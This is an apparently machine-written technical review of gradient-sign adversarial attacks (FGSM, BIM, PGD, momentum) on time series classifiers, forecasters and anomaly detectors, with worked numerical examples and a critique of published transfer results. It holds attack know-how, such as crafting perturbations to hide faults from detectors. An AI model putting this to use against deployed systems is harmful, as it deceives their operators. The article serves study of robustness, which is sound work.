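# Iterative gradient-sign attacks on time series: momentum, neighbouring time steps and transfer between models

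## How a gradient-sign attack changes a time series

A time series is a sequence of measurements in order of time, such as a household's hourly electricity use, the reported positions of an aircraft or the noise of an engine. Neural networks classify such series, forecast them and search them for faults. A gradient-sign attack makes a network fail at one of these tasks by changing its input slightly. The attacker first computes the gradient of the network's error, which gives the rate at which the error changes as each input value increases. The attacker then keeps only the sign of each rate and moves every value by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the error. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example and the change, δ, the perturbation.

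These attacks come from work on images. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) repeated the step at a smaller size and named this the basic iterative method (BIM). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) studied the same iteration as a form of projected gradient descent (PGD) and started it from many random points near the input.

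In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019) applied FGSM and BIM to 85 public datasets. In one example, the series is a spectrograph of coffee beans that a network correctly classified as Robusta. After a small perturbation to the series, the network classified the beans as Arabica, which sells for more.

### Tasks, windows and losses

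A classifier takes a time series window, a stretch of L consecutive observations, and returns a probability for each class. Training minimises a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is −log p when the model gives the true class probability p. At p = 0.9 the loss is about 0.11, and at p = 0.1 it is about 2.3. The attacker leaves the trained model unchanged and alters the window to raise this loss. The attacker does not need to know the true class. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues attacked their test series without the test labels, using the model's own prediction in place of the true class.

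Forecasting models work on overlapping windows. In the usual arrangement, which Su, Bao and Zhang (2026) describe in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, window n holds the observations from time stamp n to n + L − 1, and the model must predict the H observations that follow. Window n + 1 starts one time stamp later, so a series of T time stamps yields T − L − H + 1 windows. Their experiments use L = H = 96. With these values, a series of 1,000 time stamps yields 809 windows, neighbouring windows share 95 observations, and an observation far from either end appears in 96 windows. An attacker who treats each window separately may change the same observation in 96 different ways.

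The loss in forecasting is usually the mean squared error between the predictions ŷ and the values y that later occur:

J = (1/H) · [(ŷ₁ − y₁)² + … + (ŷ_H − y_H)²]

This formula contains the true future. Someone tampering with old records can look it up, while an attacker on live data cannot.

An anomaly detector gives each observation or window a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Many detectors learn to reconstruct normal data, so they should reconstruct anomalies badly. The detector in *Robust and Explainable Detector of Time Series Anomaly via Augmenting Multiclass Pseudo-Anomalies* (2025) computes the squared distance ‖x − x̂‖² between the input x and its reconstruction x̂, and adds a second score for the type of anomaly. *ARTA* (2026) compares three ways of scoring and finds that reconstruction error alone works best on most benchmarks.

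An attacker can raise the anomaly score of normal data to cause false alarms, or lower the score of anomalous data to hide a fault. The attacker maximises the score s(x) for a normal input and −s(x) for an anomalous one. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) adapts PGD to image detectors this way, and the same method applies unchanged to time series. The perturbation changes both x and its reconstruction, so the gradient must pass through both.

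Practitioners commonly normalise the data before training a model for any of these tasks. They subtract each variable's mean and divide by its standard deviation, so a value of 2 means two standard deviations above the mean. The units matter a good deal when comparing attacks.

### One step: FGSM

The attacker works within a budget ε, the largest change allowed to any single value. In mathematical terms the budget limits the max norm (or L∞ norm) of δ, which is the size of its largest component. Write g₁, …, g_L for the gradient of the loss at the L values of a window with one variable. For small changes the loss is close to its linear estimate:

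J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_Lδ_L

Each δ appears in one term only, so the attacker can maximise the terms one by one. The product g₁δ₁ is largest when δ₁ has the same sign as g₁ and the full size ε, and it then equals ε|g₁|. The same holds for every other value, which gives the FGSM perturbation and its predicted gain:

δ = ε · sign(g)

gain = ε · (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_L|)

For a window of three values with gradient (0.8, −0.1, 0.3) and a budget of 0.1, the perturbation is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) and the predicted gain is 0.08 + 0.01 + 0.03 = 0.12. The second value moves as far as the first, although it contributes only a twelfth of the gain, because the max norm limits each value's change separately. If the limit applied to the Euclidean length of δ instead, the best perturbation would be proportional to the gradient, and most of the change would be in the first value.

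Random noise of the same size is far less effective. If each value moves by +0.1 or −0.1 at random, the predicted gain averages zero because the products of change and gradient cancel. When the signs of the changes match those of the gradient, the products add up to εmL, where L is the number of values and m is their average absolute gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues used this growth with L to explain why high-dimensional inputs are vulnerable to changes too small to notice. It also fits the results of Ismail Fawaz and colleagues, who found short series harder to attack. ItalyPowerDemand, whose series have only 24 values, was the second hardest of their 85 datasets, and FGSM needed an ε of at least 0.3 on the example they plotted from it.

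FGSM is exact for logistic regression, as Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out. In their test on handwritten 3s and 7s, with pixel values between 0 and 1, a logistic model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. For a deep network, the linear estimate holds only near the original input.

### Absolute and relative budgets

How much change a budget of 0.1 allows depends on how the budget is defined. Suppose a meter's readings have a mean of 500 watts and a standard deviation of 100 watts. On normalised data, ε = 0.1 allows a change of up to a tenth of a standard deviation, or 10 watts, at every time stamp. A budget of 10% of each reading allows larger changes at high readings than at low ones. Applying the 10% to the normalised value gives a different limit again.

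| Reading | Normalised value | ε = 0.1 on normalised data | 10% of the reading | 10% of the normalised value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 W | −2 | ±10 W | ±30 W | ±20 W |
| 500 W | 0 | ±10 W | ±50 W | no change |
| 700 W | 2 | ±10 W | ±70 W | ±20 W |

Su and colleagues use a relative budget of 10%, so the change at time stamp t may not exceed 0.1 · |v_t|, where v_t is the observed value. With a relative budget, the FGSM step at each time stamp becomes ε · |v_t| · sign(g_t). The absolute value is needed because multiplying by v_t itself, as their printed update does, would move negative values in the direction that lowers the loss.

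Absolute budgets also vary in size. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues set ε to 0.1, following the image literature. *GENADA* (Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues, 2026) used ε between 0.3 and 0.4 against classifiers of normalised series, which would be 30 to 40 watts on the meter above. Success figures from experiments with such different budgets should not be ranked together.

### Repeated steps: BIM and PGD

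BIM replaces the single step of size ε with K steps of a smaller size α. It recomputes the gradient before each of them:

1. Start from the clean window, with δ⁰ = 0.
2. At iteration k, compute the gradient of the loss at x + δᵏ.
3. Add α · sign(gradient) to δᵏ.
4. Clip the result: set any component above ε to ε, and any component below −ε to −ε.
5. Repeat from step 2 until K iterations are complete.

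The repetition pays when the loss bends away from its linear estimate. In the three-value example, suppose that the first two values interact, so that the true rise in loss is

0.8δ₁ − 0.1δ₂ + 0.3δ₃ + 4δ₁δ₂

The gradient at the clean window is still (0.8, −0.1, 0.3), so FGSM still produces the perturbation (0.1, −0.1, 0.1). The interaction term now subtracts 0.04, so the loss rises by 0.08 instead of the predicted 0.12. BIM with α = 0.05 runs as follows.

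| Step | Gradient before the step | Perturbation after clipping | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, −0.1, 0.3) | (0.05, −0.05, 0.05) | 0.05 |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | (0.10, 0.00, 0.10) | 0.11 |
| 3 | (0.8, 0.3, 0.3) | (0.10, 0.05, 0.10) | 0.125 |
| 4 | (1.0, 0.3, 0.3) | (0.10, 0.10, 0.10) | 0.14 |

Once the first value has risen by 0.05, the second component of the gradient changes sign, so BIM starts moving the second value in the opposite direction. From the third step on, clipping keeps the first and third values at the edge of the budget while the second moves to the edge as well. The final perturbation differs from FGSM's in one sign and raises the loss by 0.14.

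Real networks are nonlinear in this way. In image experiments by Mądry and colleagues, PGD's perturbations matched the initial gradient less closely as they grew, and some pointed partly against it.

The example also shows why the choice of α and K matters. Two steps of 0.05 could move a value from zero to the edge, but an attack that stopped there would have gained only 0.11. The second value reversed during the remaining steps. Kurakin and colleagues also allowed extra steps. They changed pixels by 1 per step on a scale of 0 to 255 and, for a budget of 16, ran 20 iterations, more than the 16 needed to reach the edge. Su and colleagues ran K = 10 iterations with α = ε/K = 0.01, so a value reaches the edge only if its gradient keeps one sign throughout.

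Without clipping, an iterative attack can exceed its budget. *Federated Learning for Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) adapts FGSM and PGD to electricity data, but its PGD formula adds a full step at every iteration and never clips the result. If the formula is run as printed, ten iterations could move a value ten times as far as FGSM with the same ε, and a comparison between the two attacks would mostly reflect the extra distance.

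PGD now commonly means BIM from a random start. Step 1 draws each component of δ⁰ uniformly between −ε and ε. The random start helps the attack avoid a poor local maximum of the loss near the clean input, and the attacker can run several starts and keep the best result. Mądry and colleagues tried 100,000 starts on each of several images. The loss levelled off after a few iterations, and its final values were close together even though the perturbations were far apart. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would find much better perturbations than PGD. Their evidence came from image classifiers and attacks run until the loss stopped rising.

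### Access to the model

FGSM, BIM and PGD all require the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which an attacker computes by backpropagation, the backward pass also used in training. FGSM requires one such pass for each window and BIM requires K. An attacker who can run this pass on the model under attack (the target) has white-box access.

An attacker with black-box access cannot see the target model's gradients. The attacker can instead use a surrogate, a second model trained for the same task, to compute the perturbation, and then feed the altered window to the target. The perturbation's effect on the target is called transfer. Baronov and colleagues advise training the surrogate on the target's own training set, with a similar architecture if possible, which assumes that the attacker knows a lot about the target. Other black-box attackers know nothing about the training but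 can submit inputs and read the outputs.

In an early demonstration in 2016, Kurakin and colleagues photographed printed adversarial images with a phone app whose model they had not used to build the attack. The app no longer recognised a washing machine.

Baronov and colleagues pose their problem as a black-box one, and their attack uses a separate generator network that produces a perturbation in a single pass. However, they train the basic version of that generator by backpropagating through the target classifier, so the attacker needs white-box access during training but not afterwards.

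### Measures of success

For classifiers, the success rate is usually the share of correctly classified inputs that the model misclassifies after the attack. Baronov and colleagues report a fooling rate, the share of all inputs whose predicted class changes. The two can differ because a change from a wrong class to the right one counts towards the fooling rate even though it improves accuracy. Other authors report the fall in accuracy, in percentage points or as a share of clean-data accuracy. A fall from 80% to 60% is 20 percentage points, or a quarter of the clean-data accuracy.

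A forecast has no class to flip, so Su and colleagues use the degradation percentage:

degradation = (error under attack − error on clean data) / error on clean data × 100%

On ETT, a dataset from electricity transformers, the mean squared error of four forecasting models averaged 0.408 on clean data and 0.433 under FGSM, a degradation of 6.1%. The same attack raised the mean absolute error by 3.9%. Squaring gives more weight to large errors, so the percentage change in one measure is a poor guide to the change in the other. The percentage is negative when a perturbation happens to improve the forecast.

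### One step against many

Kurakin and colleagues found in 2016 that BIM worked better than FGSM on images at small and moderate budgets, because its finer changes caused misclassification without destroying the picture. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues reported in 2019 that BIM was also stronger on time series. Against ResNet, a convolutional network with shortcut connections, FGSM reduced accuracy by an average of 43.2% over the 85 datasets, and BIM by 56.89%. On FordA, a dataset of engine noise, raising ε let BIM reduce accuracy almost to zero but did not make FGSM more effective.

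Repeating the step usually helps against newer classifiers too. Baronov and colleagues compared FGSM with a ten-step version equivalent to BIM on three datasets and three architectures, and the ten-step attack had the higher fooling rate in eight of the nine pairings. The widest gap was on GunPoint, a dataset of hand movements, where the rate against a convolutional network rose from 0.064 with FGSM to 0.989 with ten steps. The exception was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, on the electricity dataset PowerCons, where the rate fell from 0.361 to 0.113. The small steps may have stalled at a local maximum of the loss that one large step passed over, though the fooling rates alone cannot confirm this.

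In forecasting, BIM's advantage over FGSM nearly disappears. In the white-box tests of Su and colleagues, BIM worsened the mean squared error by 6.3% on ETT and 7.5% on a dataset of electricity consumption, while FGSM worsened it by 6.1% and 8.0%. On road traffic data, the two attacks produced the same errors to three decimals for all four models. A loss that is almost linear within the budget would give identical results, because no gradient changes sign and ten steps of ε/10 end at the same point as one step of ε. The tests put both attacks at a disadvantage, because Su and colleagues required a single change per time stamp and picked it at random from the changes for overlapping windows.

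PGD was weaker than BIM on all three datasets, with 4.6% on ETT, although Su and colleagues describe it as the stronger method. Their step size is a likely reason. Ten steps of ε/10 move a value by at most ε. A value that starts at −ε and rises at every step ends at zero, and the average final change over all random starts is three quarters of ε. On a linear loss, PGD would achieve about three quarters of FGSM's gain, which for ETT is 4.6%. Twenty steps of the same size would let every value reach the full change of ε from any start.

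## Transfer between time series models: what has been measured

Transfer is the effect on the target of adding a perturbation δ, built on a surrogate, to a window x. For a classifier, the natural measure is the share of correctly classified windows that the target gets wrong after the attack:

transfer rate = (windows the target gets right at x and wrong at x + δ) / (windows the target gets right at x)

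The count excludes windows that the target misclassifies even without the attack, because those errors would otherwise be counted as transfer. For a forecaster, the corresponding measure is the degradation percentage, computed from the target's errors.

Some of the experiments below use targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses a particular wrong output, such as the class "sitting", and lowers the loss for it. "Targeted" refers to this chosen output, not to the target model. An untargeted attack is much easier because any wrong class counts as a success.

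### What the attacker has

Transfer tests differ in how much the surrogate shares with the target. In a test across architectures, both models are trained on the same data, and the attacker lacks only the target's design and weights. This is a strong assumption because companies often keep their training data private. In a test across training data, the attacker has data for the same task from other people or another dataset. In a test across sensors, the surrogate is trained on data from a different device, or from the same kind of device worn elsewhere on the body.

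Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2020), in *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems*, ran all of these tests on models that recognise activities such as walking and sitting from accelerometer readings. Their attacker has full access to the surrogate, but can only submit inputs to the target and see which class it returns. To move windows between datasets, they chose recordings all made at 50 readings per second, cut them into windows of 128 readings and rescaled the values to between −1 and 1. A real attacker would have to find out these settings and also need a way to alter the target's input.

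### Different architectures, same training data

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues perturbed the test series using a ResNet's gradients, then gave them to a fully convolutional network (FCN) trained on the same data. With ε = 0.1, the FCN's accuracy fell by an average of 38.2% under FGSM and 42.8% under BIM across the 85 datasets.

They do not state whether these are percentage points or shares of the clean-data accuracy, but one of their white-box results suggests percentage points. On Beef, a dataset of meat spectrographs with 30 test series, they report falls of 56.7% and 66.7%, which match 17 and 20 series out of 30. If the falls were shares of clean-data accuracy, the denominator would be the number of series the network first classified correctly, and no denominator below 30 can produce 56.7%. If the averages follow the same convention, the FCN lost 38.2 and 42.8 points.

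In the white-box setting, FGSM lowered the ResNet's accuracy by 43.2 points and BIM lowered it by 56.9. BIM's lead over FGSM shrank from 13.7 points on the ResNet, which served as the surrogate, to 4.6 on the target. Both networks are convolutional, so this was a fairly easy case for transfer.

Mode and Hoque (2020), in *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning for Multivariate Time Series Regression*, compared models that differ more. They trained a convolutional network (CNN) and two recurrent networks, an LSTM and a GRU, which process a window one time step at a time. The models forecast a household's power consumption from the previous 14 hours of readings and Google's share price from the previous 60 days. FGSM and BIM both had a budget of 0.2, and BIM took 200 steps of 0.001. The table gives the percentage rise in root mean squared error, with FGSM before the slash and BIM after it. Where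 surrogate and target are the same model, the attack is white-box.

| Data | Surrogate | Target: CNN | Target: LSTM | Target: GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | CNN | 19.9 / 25.9 | 10.2 / 18.7 | 10.8 / 18.1 |
| Power | LSTM | 8.3 / 16.9 | 12.3 / 22.9 | 7.5 / 11.2 |
| Power | GRU | 9.2 / 16.5 | 6.6 / 11.7 | 11.0 / 21.7 |
| Stock | CNN | 16.0 / 35.2 | 16.9 / 24.1 | 16.2 / 23.4 |
| Stock | LSTM | 13.1 / 18.6 | 12.9 / 27.2 | 11.1 / 16.4 |
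| Stock | GRU | 13.8 / 19.7 | 11.6 / 16.3 | 13.1 / 28.9 |

BIM did more damage than FGSM in all twelve transfers. The CNN was the best surrogate on both datasets. On the stock data, BIM perturbations computed on the CNN raised the GRU's error by 23.4%, compared with 28.9% when the attacker used the GRU's own gradients.

On the stock data, FGSM perturbations computed from the CNN harmed the two recurrent networks more than perturbations from their own gradients. The LSTM's error rose by 16.9% in the transfer attack and by 12.9% in the white-box attack. A single step of 0.2 was probably too long for the LSTM's gradient at the clean window to indicate reliably how the error would change. Mode and Hoque give one figure per pairing, so differences of one or two percentage points could easily come from randomness in training.

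### From convolutional to recurrent models and back

Koren, Ke and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Interaction Attack*, found a far larger difference between the two directions. Their models take one person's skeleton movements, recorded with a depth camera, and predict how a second person will move in response. The attack is targeted and in one example makes the model answer a handshake with a punch. Like PGD, it takes repeated gradient-sign steps, using a loss that also keeps the altered movement smooth. An attack counts as successful if the predicted movement comes within a set distance of the chosen reaction, which the researchers derived from the answers of 82 human judges.

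The attacks targeted a temporal convolutional network (TCN) and a recurrent network called DeepGRU, and changed only the depth of each joint, which ranges from 0 to about 7.8. At perturbation budgets of 0.375 to 0.45, perturbations built on the TCN fooled DeepGRU more than 80% of the time for almost all of the chosen reactions. Perturbations built on DeepGRU fooled the TCN only about 30% of the time, whatever the budget.

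Koren and colleagues suspect that convolutional layers are more robust than recurrent units. They reason that a perturbation has to change the high-level features passed between the TCN's convolutional layers to fool it, which a perturbation built on DeepGRU never had to do. Their white-box results fit the suggestion that convolutional layers are more robust, since almost complete success required a budget of 0.375 to 0.45 against the TCN, compared with 0.225 to 0.3 against DeepGRU.

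These white-box results also allow a simpler explanation. The TCN's perturbations were tested on DeepGRU at up to twice the budget that a white-box attack on DeepGRU needed, so even perturbations poorly suited to DeepGRU might have succeeded. DeepGRU's perturbations had no such margin against the TCN. A fairer test would set each target's budget at the same multiple of what a white-box attack on it requires.

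Transfer may not account for all of the 30% either. If the perturbations had caused these successes, a larger budget should have produced more of them. The attacks aimed the test recordings at each of the eight kinds of reaction in the dataset, presumably including the one a recording already showed, so some predictions may have been close enough to the chosen reaction to count as successes before any attack.

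In Mode and Hoque's forecasting experiments, the CNN was the best surrogate but also the easiest model to attack on both datasets, which counts against the idea that perturbations transfer because the surrogate is robust. Transfer from the CNN to the recurrent networks was only modestly better than the reverse. With BIM on the stock data, perturbations made on the CNN raised the LSTM's error by 24.1%, while those made on the LSTM raised the CNN's error by 18.6%.

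Attacks built on convolutional surrogates do not always work well against recurrent targets. Belkhouja and Doppa (2022), in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, built targeted attacks on a CNN and tried them on an LSTM and a GRU. Their method, which is not a gradient-sign attack, transforms the series with a polynomial and keeps statistics such as the mean close to their original values. Across nine datasets, the success rate ranged from 5.5% on pen trajectories of handwritten characters to 89% on a simulated dataset with three classes. Because results vary so much between datasets, a single dataset such as that of Koren and colleagues is weak evidence about the architectures themselves.

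### Different people and different sensors

Sah and Ghasemzadeh tested transfer between people by dividing the volunteers in each of three datasets into two groups and training a CNN of the same design on each group. Untargeted attacks transferred well between the two models, but targeted attacks failed on all three datasets. Transfer was weakest on Daily Log, which seven people recorded with phones and watches during their daily routines. On that dataset, the surrogate correctly classified only 25.28% of the other group's clean windows, compared with more than 60% on the other two datasets. The two models had learned less in common, which may be why fewer perturbations transferred.

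*Temporal Adversarial Attacks on Time Series and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kurniawan, Putra and colleagues, 2026), a survey posted before peer review, puts transfer between sensors at 0% to 80%, "depending on body placement and modality". Its references include a 2019 entry for Sah and Ghasemzadeh, and the figures match the abstract of the 2020 paper by the same two researchers. However, that abstract gives the range for the success of targeted attacks in general. The 2020 paper's experiments used only accelerometers, so they cannot show how transfer depends on the type of sensor.

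The 80% figure comes from one of three tests on MHEALTH, a dataset in which ten volunteers wore accelerometers on the chest, right wrist and left ankle. The target class for the attacks was "sitting".

| Surrogate's sensor | Target's sensor | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right wrist | Chest | up to 80% | above 90% at best |
| Chest | Left ankle | almost 0% | 0% to 40% |
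| Left ankle | Right wrist | almost 0% | up to 98% |

Sah and Ghasemzadeh attribute the pattern to distance, since the wrist is closer to the chest than the ankle is. The untargeted results do not fit this explanation, because the highest rate was between ankle and wrist. The surrogates' accuracy on the targets' data does not explain the pattern either. The ankle model classified 22.06% of clean wrist windows correctly and the wrist model 18.69% of clean chest windows, but only the wrist model's targeted attacks transferred.

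The untargeted rates are also hard to interpret, because they count every window that the target model gets wrong after the attack, including those it already got wrong. The chest model misclassified about 76% of clean wrist windows, so if the attacked windows came from the wrist, most of a 90% success rate would be unrelated to the perturbation. The 80% rate has a similar weakness, because the chest model may label many clean wrist windows "sitting". Separating the effect of the attack from that of the change of sensor would require the same rates for unaltered windows.

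### BIM against FGSM

Researchers working on images had reported that BIM transfers worse than FGSM. They attributed this to the repeated steps, which fit the perturbation too closely to peculiarities of the surrogate that the target does not share. On time series, Ismail Fawaz et al. and Mode and Hoque found instead that BIM does more damage to the target than FGSM.

The two findings are easier to reconcile when each attack's effect on the target is measured as a share of its effect on the surrogate. In Ismail Fawaz and colleagues' results, FGSM kept 88% of its effect (38.2 of 43.2 points) and BIM kept 75% (42.8 of 56.9). In Mode and Hoque's results, FGSM kept the larger share in nine of twelve transfers, including all six on the stock data. BIM lost a larger share of its effect in transfer, as the image researchers' explanation predicts, but it still did more damage to the target because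 its effect on the surrogate was so much larger.

If this is right, BIM should fall behind FGSM when the surrogate and the target have less in common. Sah and Ghasemzadeh's experiments largely support this. They first built attacks on a neural network and tried them on five other types of classifier, including decision trees and support vector machines, all trained on the same data. The models took 45 statistical features of each window as input, and the attacks altered these features directly, with a budget of 0.5. In practice, an attacker would still have to find a signal that produces the altered features. Across three datasets, BIM had the higher untargeted success rate in seven of the fifteen pairings of classifier and dataset, and FGSM in eight.

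On Daily Log, FGSM succeeded more often than BIM against all five classifiers. It succeeded on 70.65% of inputs to the support vector machine, compared with 52.11% for BIM. But BIM was the stronger attack on the surrogate itself, at 89.41% compared with 78.05% for FGSM.

FGSM's advantage was clearer when the models' training data also differed. Both models in these tests were CNNs of the same design that took raw windows as input. The third dataset, UCI, came from 30 people who wore a smartphone at the waist. The table gives the success rate of untargeted attacks on the target model, in per cent.

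| Budget | UCI to MHEALTH: FGSM | UCI to MHEALTH: BIM | Daily Log to UCI: FGSM | Daily Log to UCI: BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 11.80 | 7.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 27.88 | 13.75 |
| 0.5 | 11.96 | 8.03 | 51.20 | 33.43 |
| 0.9 | 36.15 | 25.78 | 82.52 | 55.09 |

FGSM transferred better than BIM in seven of the eight comparisons, and in the eighth both attacks failed almost completely. BIM was stronger on the surrogates in all eight. Targeted attacks never worked from UCI to MHEALTH, and their success rate from Daily Log to UCI was at most 11.51%.

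The size of the perturbations may account for part of FGSM's lead. FGSM moves every value by the full ε, while BIM may leave some values short of it. A budget of 0.9 is nearly half the range from −1 to 1, and a change that large in almost any direction could cause a misclassification. Random noise of the same size would be a useful control. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because BIM transferred better than FGSM in Mode and Hoque's tests, where it could also reach the limit only if every step went the same way.

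The evidence therefore suggests that BIM transfers better when the surrogate and target are neural networks trained on the same data, and that FGSM transfers better when the attacker has only data from other sources. This evidence comes from small models from 2019 and 2020, and the studies differ in task and budget as well as in training data. A direct test would vary only the surrogate's training data.

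The newer results of Baronov and colleagues cover both attacks and include a transformer, PatchTST, among the targets, but they do not settle the question because the higher fooling rates of the ten-step attack come from white-box tests. They use "transferability" to mean that their perturbation generator can have a different architecture from the target whose gradients train it. A second version of the generator learns by imitating stored perturbations, but producing these still requires the target's gradients, since they come from a ten-step attack on it. Su and colleagues measured transfer between forecasting models in 2026 to test attacks that accumulate gradients.

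Sah and Ghasemzadeh had already tried one such attack in 2020, BIM with momentum, which takes the sign of a running sum of gradients instead of the current gradient. In the tests between datasets, momentum raised BIM's success rate on the target in seven of eight cases and left it unchanged in the other. From UCI to MHEALTH at the largest budget, the rate rose from 25.78% to 40.23%, above FGSM's 36.15%. From Daily Log to UCI, FGSM still had a higher success rate than BIM with momentum at every budget.

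## Accumulating gradients over iterations

BIM uses each gradient for one step and then discards it, while an attack with momentum keeps a running sum of the gradients. Momentum comes from the heavy-ball method for numerical optimisation, which Boris Polyak published in 1964, and is common in training neural networks. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, added it to BIM to attack image classifiers, calling the result the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM). MI-FGSM works on a time series window without modification because it treats any input as a list of numbers.

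### The algorithm

The attacker chooses a budget ε, a number of iterations K and a decay factor μ, and sets the step size α to ε/K. Below, gᵏ is the gradient of the loss at x + δᵏ, and mᵏ is the momentum, which has one component for each value in the window.

1. Start from the clean window with nothing accumulated: δ⁰ = 0 and m⁰ = 0.
2. At iteration k, compute gᵏ by backpropagation.
3. Divide gᵏ by the sum of its absolute values, written ‖gᵏ‖₁.
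4. Shrink the old momentum by the decay factor and add the new gradient: mᵏ⁺¹ = μ · mᵏ + gᵏ / ‖gᵏ‖₁.
5. Take a step along the sign of the momentum: δᵏ + α · sign(mᵏ⁺¹).
6. Clip every component to between −ε and ε, which gives δᵏ⁺¹.
7. Repeat from step 2 until K iterations are complete.

Each iteration needs one backward pass, as in BIM, so momentum adds almost nothing to the cost.

Dong and colleagues introduced the division in step 3 because the gradient's size varied between iterations. With cross-entropy, the gradient is roughly proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the true class, so it is about fifty times larger at p = 0.5 than at p = 0.99. Without the division, gradients from late in a successful attack would far outweigh the earlier ones. The division is unnecessary in BIM because dividing a gradient by a positive number doesn't change its signs.

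The decay factor μ controls how quickly old gradients lose weight. At μ = 0 the momentum is just the current gradient, and MI-FGSM becomes BIM. At μ = 0.5 a gradient from three iterations ago has an eighth of its original weight, and at μ = 1 all gradients have equal weight. Dong and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2 on images and found that transfer peaked at about μ = 1. Su and colleagues also use μ = 1 for forecasting.

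The algorithm published by Dong and colleagues does not clip the perturbation, because K steps of size ε/K cannot exceed the budget ε. Clipping is necessary if the attacker uses larger steps, more iterations or a random start.

Some papers on images call this accumulation "temporal" momentum and number the iterations with t. There, "temporal" refers to the order of the iterations, not the time axis of a series. Step 4 adds up gradients separately for each time stamp, without combining neighbouring time stamps.

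### What momentum does to a reversal

Suppose a window has two values, the attack takes three steps of ε/3 with μ = 1, and the successive normalised gradients are (0.6, 0.4), (−0.2, 0.8) and (−0.2, 0.8).

| Step | Normalised gradient | Momentum | BIM's perturbation | MI-FGSM's perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.4) | (ε/3, ε/3) | (ε/3, ε/3) |
| 2 | (−0.2, 0.8) | (0.4, 1.2) | (0, 2ε/3) | (2ε/3, 2ε/3) |
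| 3 | (−0.2, 0.8) | (0.2, 2.0) | (−ε/3, ε) | (ε, ε) |

BIM moves the first value up once and down twice, so it ends at −ε/3. MI-FGSM keeps moving it up, because the early gradient of 0.6 outweighs the two later ones of −0.2. With μ = 0.5, the momentum for the first value would be 0.6, 0.1 and −0.15, and the value would end at ε/3. Using the same gradients for both attacks is a simplification, because after the second step the attacks are at different points and would normally compute different gradients.

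Keeping to the early direction helps when the gradient reverses only locally. Suppose that as the first value increases, the loss rises to a small peak, dips, and then rises to a higher peak at the edge of the budget. BIM steps over the small peak, finds a negative gradient and steps back, and can alternate between these two points until its iterations run out. MI-FGSM crosses the dip if the earlier gradients are large enough.

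The same persistence is harmful when the early direction was wrong. The three-value example used earlier to compare FGSM and BIM shows this after a small change, with the interaction term reduced from 4δ₁δ₂ to 3δ₁δ₂:

rise in loss = 0.8δ₁ − 0.1δ₂ + 0.3δ₃ + 3δ₁δ₂

The budget is 0.1 and each attack takes four steps of 0.05. Both attacks move the first and third values straight to 0.1, so only the second value differs.

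| Step | BIM: second value | MI-FGSM: normalised gradient | MI-FGSM: momentum | MI-FGSM: second value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.03 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.17 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.00 |

The gradient for the second value turns positive at the second step, and BIM reverses immediately. MI-FGSM takes one more step in the wrong direction, which it then has to undo. BIM ultimately raises the loss by 0.13 and MI-FGSM by 0.11. Two more steps would bring MI-FGSM to 0.13 as well, but an attacker who sets α = ε/K has no extra steps. With the original interaction term of 4δ₁δ₂, the new gradient would immediately outweigh the old one, and the two attacks would take identical steps.

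### Results on images

Dong and colleagues tested the attack in 2017 on 1,000 images that all their models classified correctly. They allowed each pixel to change by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255 and ran ten iterations with μ = 1. The table gives the percentage of images misclassified when the surrogate was Inception v3, a convolutional network.

| Target | FGSM | BIM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
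| Inception v3 (white-box) | 72.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Inception v4 | 28.2 | 22.8 | 48.8 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 26.2 | 19.9 | 48.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 25.3 | 16.2 | 35.6 |
| Inception v3 trained to resist attacks | 11.3 | 7.5 | 15.1 |

BIM transferred worse than FGSM, but adding momentum to BIM (MI-FGSM) made it transfer better than FGSM without weakening the white-box attack. MI-FGSM had the highest success rate in all 24 transfers from a single surrogate. Against models trained to resist attacks, however, its best rate was only 26.1%.

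Using several surrogates helped about as much as adding momentum. Against Inception v3, the best single surrogate gave success rates of 37.8% with BIM and 69.8% with MI-FGSM. Averaging the class scores of three surrogates raised these rates to 72.1% and 87.9%, so BIM with three surrogates did slightly better than MI-FGSM with one.

The same team won both attack tracks of a competition at the NIPS machine learning conference in 2017. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) report that the team's untargeted attack succeeded 78.2% of the time across the submitted defences, compared with 34.6% for an FGSM baseline. The attack combined momentum with eight surrogates, so its score does not isolate the effect of momentum. The runner-up scored 77.7%, and its lowest success rate against any single defence was 34.1%, compared with 13.6% for the winner.

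For time series, momentum also improved BIM's transfer in Sah and Ghasemzadeh's activity-recognition tests. In forecasting, MI-FGSM sometimes scores exactly the same as BIM and FGSM.

### When FGSM, BIM and MI-FGSM are the same attack

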